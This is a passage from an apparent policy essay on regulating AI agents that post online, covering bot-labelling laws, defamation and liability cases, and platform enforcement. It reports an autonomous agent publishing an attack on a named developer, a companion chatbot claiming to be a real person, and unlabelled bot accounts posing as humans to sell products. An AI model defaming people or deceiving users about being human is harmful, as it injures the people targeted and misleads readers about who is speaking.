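Suppose an agent on X praises a token that its operator holds. The account can meet X's rules on automation if it is labeled as automated, names its operator and doesn't pester strangers. California's bot law doesn't apply, because the account is open about being a bot. In Europe, the label would probably satisfy the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. The operator could therefore comply with all of these rules about AI without disclosing that it holds the token, the fact a buyer most needs to know.

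Older laws deal with that better. The US Securities Act requires people who are paid to promote a security to disclose the payment, whether or not they use software. However, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on deceptive practices is wider, and its guidance on endorsements calls for disclosure of financial connections that the audience wouldn't expect. Even these rules would be hard to apply to GOAT, because strangers had sent Truth Terminal the tokens without any agreement that it would promote them.

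### An agent that attacks a named person

Disclosure would have done little for Shambaugh because he already knew that an AI had written about him. His problem was what he called "zero traceability". GitHub's terms made the operator responsible to GitHub but did not give him the operator's name. California's bot law would not have helped either, since the agent was not selling anything or seeking votes.

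In the United States, he would have to turn to defamation law. A claim requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, publication to someone else, and fault by the defendant. Much of the attack, such as the accusations of insecurity and hypocrisy, would probably count as opinion. A false statement about his actions would be a better basis for a suit.

Fault is the unusual part, because by the operator's account nobody had read the post before it was published. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person has had to show at least negligence. Shambaugh's lawyer could argue that a careful person would not combine a combative persona with orders to blog frequently and answer comments without supervision. The operator could reply that the harm was hard to foresee because agents had rarely attacked anyone before, though that defence gets weaker as more cases are publicised.

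A public figure must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never reads the posts has no such doubts, so not reading them could help in court. That advantage shrinks after a complaint. Once MJ Rathbun's operator heard about the angry reactions, they could hardly claim ignorance, and they let the agent run for six more days.

Courts have so far dealt mainly with chatbots that answer a single user. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer soon found it was false, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the host had suffered no proven harm. An agent's public blog post would differ on most of these points. Many people can read it, it may have no warning, and some readers will believe it, as some did in Shambaugh's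 case.

An operator would also find it hard to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, much as Nickel had argued for his imaginary airline a decade earlier. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts. California has gone further with a statute that, since January 2026, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in civil cases that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

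The victim first has to find the operator. A plaintiff can sue an unknown person and ask a court to order the platform to reveal what it knows about them. Many American courts follow *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), which requires the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous speaker and to produce evidence for the claim. These requirements protect critics from companies that sue only to unmask them. But meeting them costs the plaintiff money, and the platform may have only a disposable email address for the operator.

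### A platform's own character

It is easy to identify who operates Grok or Meta's characters, but harder to keep the AI disclosure in view. Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with "Big sis Billie" opened with an AI notice that soon scrolled off the screen. New York's law, which took effect after his death, would require a reminder at least every three hours. That is an improvement, although a bot could still claim repeatedly to be real between reminders. California's test may suit such a case better, because when a character claims to be human, it is easy to show that a reasonable person could be misled. The companion laws fit Grok's public replies less well, because legislators aimed them at bots that sustain a relationship with a user.

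Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from liability for information that somebody else provides, including defamatory posts by users. It would probably protect GitHub for hosting MJ Rathbun's website. It is much less likely to protect xAI for Grok's answers, because xAI's own model writes them, though users' prompts complicate the argument. In Germany, the Hamburg Regional Court has treated one of Grok's answers as xAI's own statement. It issued a preliminary injunction against the company in September 2025 after Grok made a false claim on X about the funding of Campact, a campaign group.

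### Who complies

The only available compliance rate for agents comes from astral100, an agent running on Claude, which reports that about 59% of the agents it has tracked on Bluesky use the label. astral100 is developing a rival labelling system and acknowledges that this gives it an interest in finding the current one inadequate. The figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because agents that hide are harder to track. If astral100 had tracked 100 agents and missed another 100 without labels, the true rate would be about 30%.

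Its examples are more informative than the percentage. In one, a group of unlabelled accounts with invented lives, including a nurse and a co-parenting father, chatted with one another about hiking and nursing shifts, apparently to sell AI-generated books. Another account, Curation Lab, carried the label and posted a formulaic critique of somebody's art about every two minutes. One critique said the lighting in a famous photographer's portrait of Frida Kahlo "could be more dramatic". The account's website sold crypto-token passes for 0.5 to 1.5 SOL. Another account described itself as a bot in its bio but did not use the label, so any filter that relied on the label would have missed it.

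Some operators will label their bots if asked politely. astral100 describes a Bluesky user who asked undisclosed bots to label themselves. Of the three bots whose responses astral100 lists, one complied within hours. The other two did not comply, including one that was sending about 142 replies a day.

Platforms publish larger numbers that are hard to interpret. Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, but this includes ordinary spam, and the total doesn't measure how many agents escaped detection. Smaller sites may not keep up. Digg, a link-sharing site that relaunched in a test version, reported that "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" had found it within hours, according to Rogelberg (2026). Digg said it had expected bots but underestimated their scale and speed.

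### The case against compulsory labels

Civil liberties groups worry that disclosure laws could threaten anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets because people may fear retaliation for unpopular views. A law that required every bot's operator to publish their name would raise the same concern. It could expose a dissident who writes every word and uses software only to translate the posts and send them at random times.

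A bare "automated" label is much less intrusive than naming the operator, because it doesn't identify anyone. Legislators could also exempt posts that a person wrote, and a platform could hold the operator's name in confidence until a court asked for it. A dissident whose name was held this way would still depend on the platform's security and on the courts of whichever country made the request.

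Another objection is that honest operators will comply and dishonest ones won't. The Bluesky examples support this. Labelling rules could also do harm, because once people expect bots to have labels, they may take an unlabelled account for a human. But a compulsory label also gives a platform a simple reason to remove an unlabelled bot, without proving that its posts were false or its operator malicious. The requirement would work better against companies with something to lose than against a foreign government.

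The most important practical objection is that enforcement will mistakenly affect human users. Suppose, for illustration, that a site has a million accounts and 5% are agents. If its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of humans, it flags 45,000 agents and 19,000 people, so about 30% of the flagged accounts are human. If only 1% of accounts are agents, it flags 9,000 agents and 19,800 people, and more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts are human. Better detectors help, but when agents are rare, even a small error rate among humans can produce more false flags than correct ones.

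The Electronic Frontier Foundation raised a similar concern about an early draft of California's bot law, which would have required platforms to act on users' reports of suspected bots. People could have used that requirement to silence opponents. Legislators dropped it, and the final law imposes no duty on platforms.

A platform can reduce the harm from mistaken flags by treating each flag as provisional and letting the user respond. Bluesky has humans review all appeals, and Reddit lets a flagged user confirm that they are a person. Confirmation checks still burden people who don't own a suitable device or who distrust face scans. They are also better at clearing people flagged by mistake than at catching hidden agents, whose operators can pass the same test in a few seconds.
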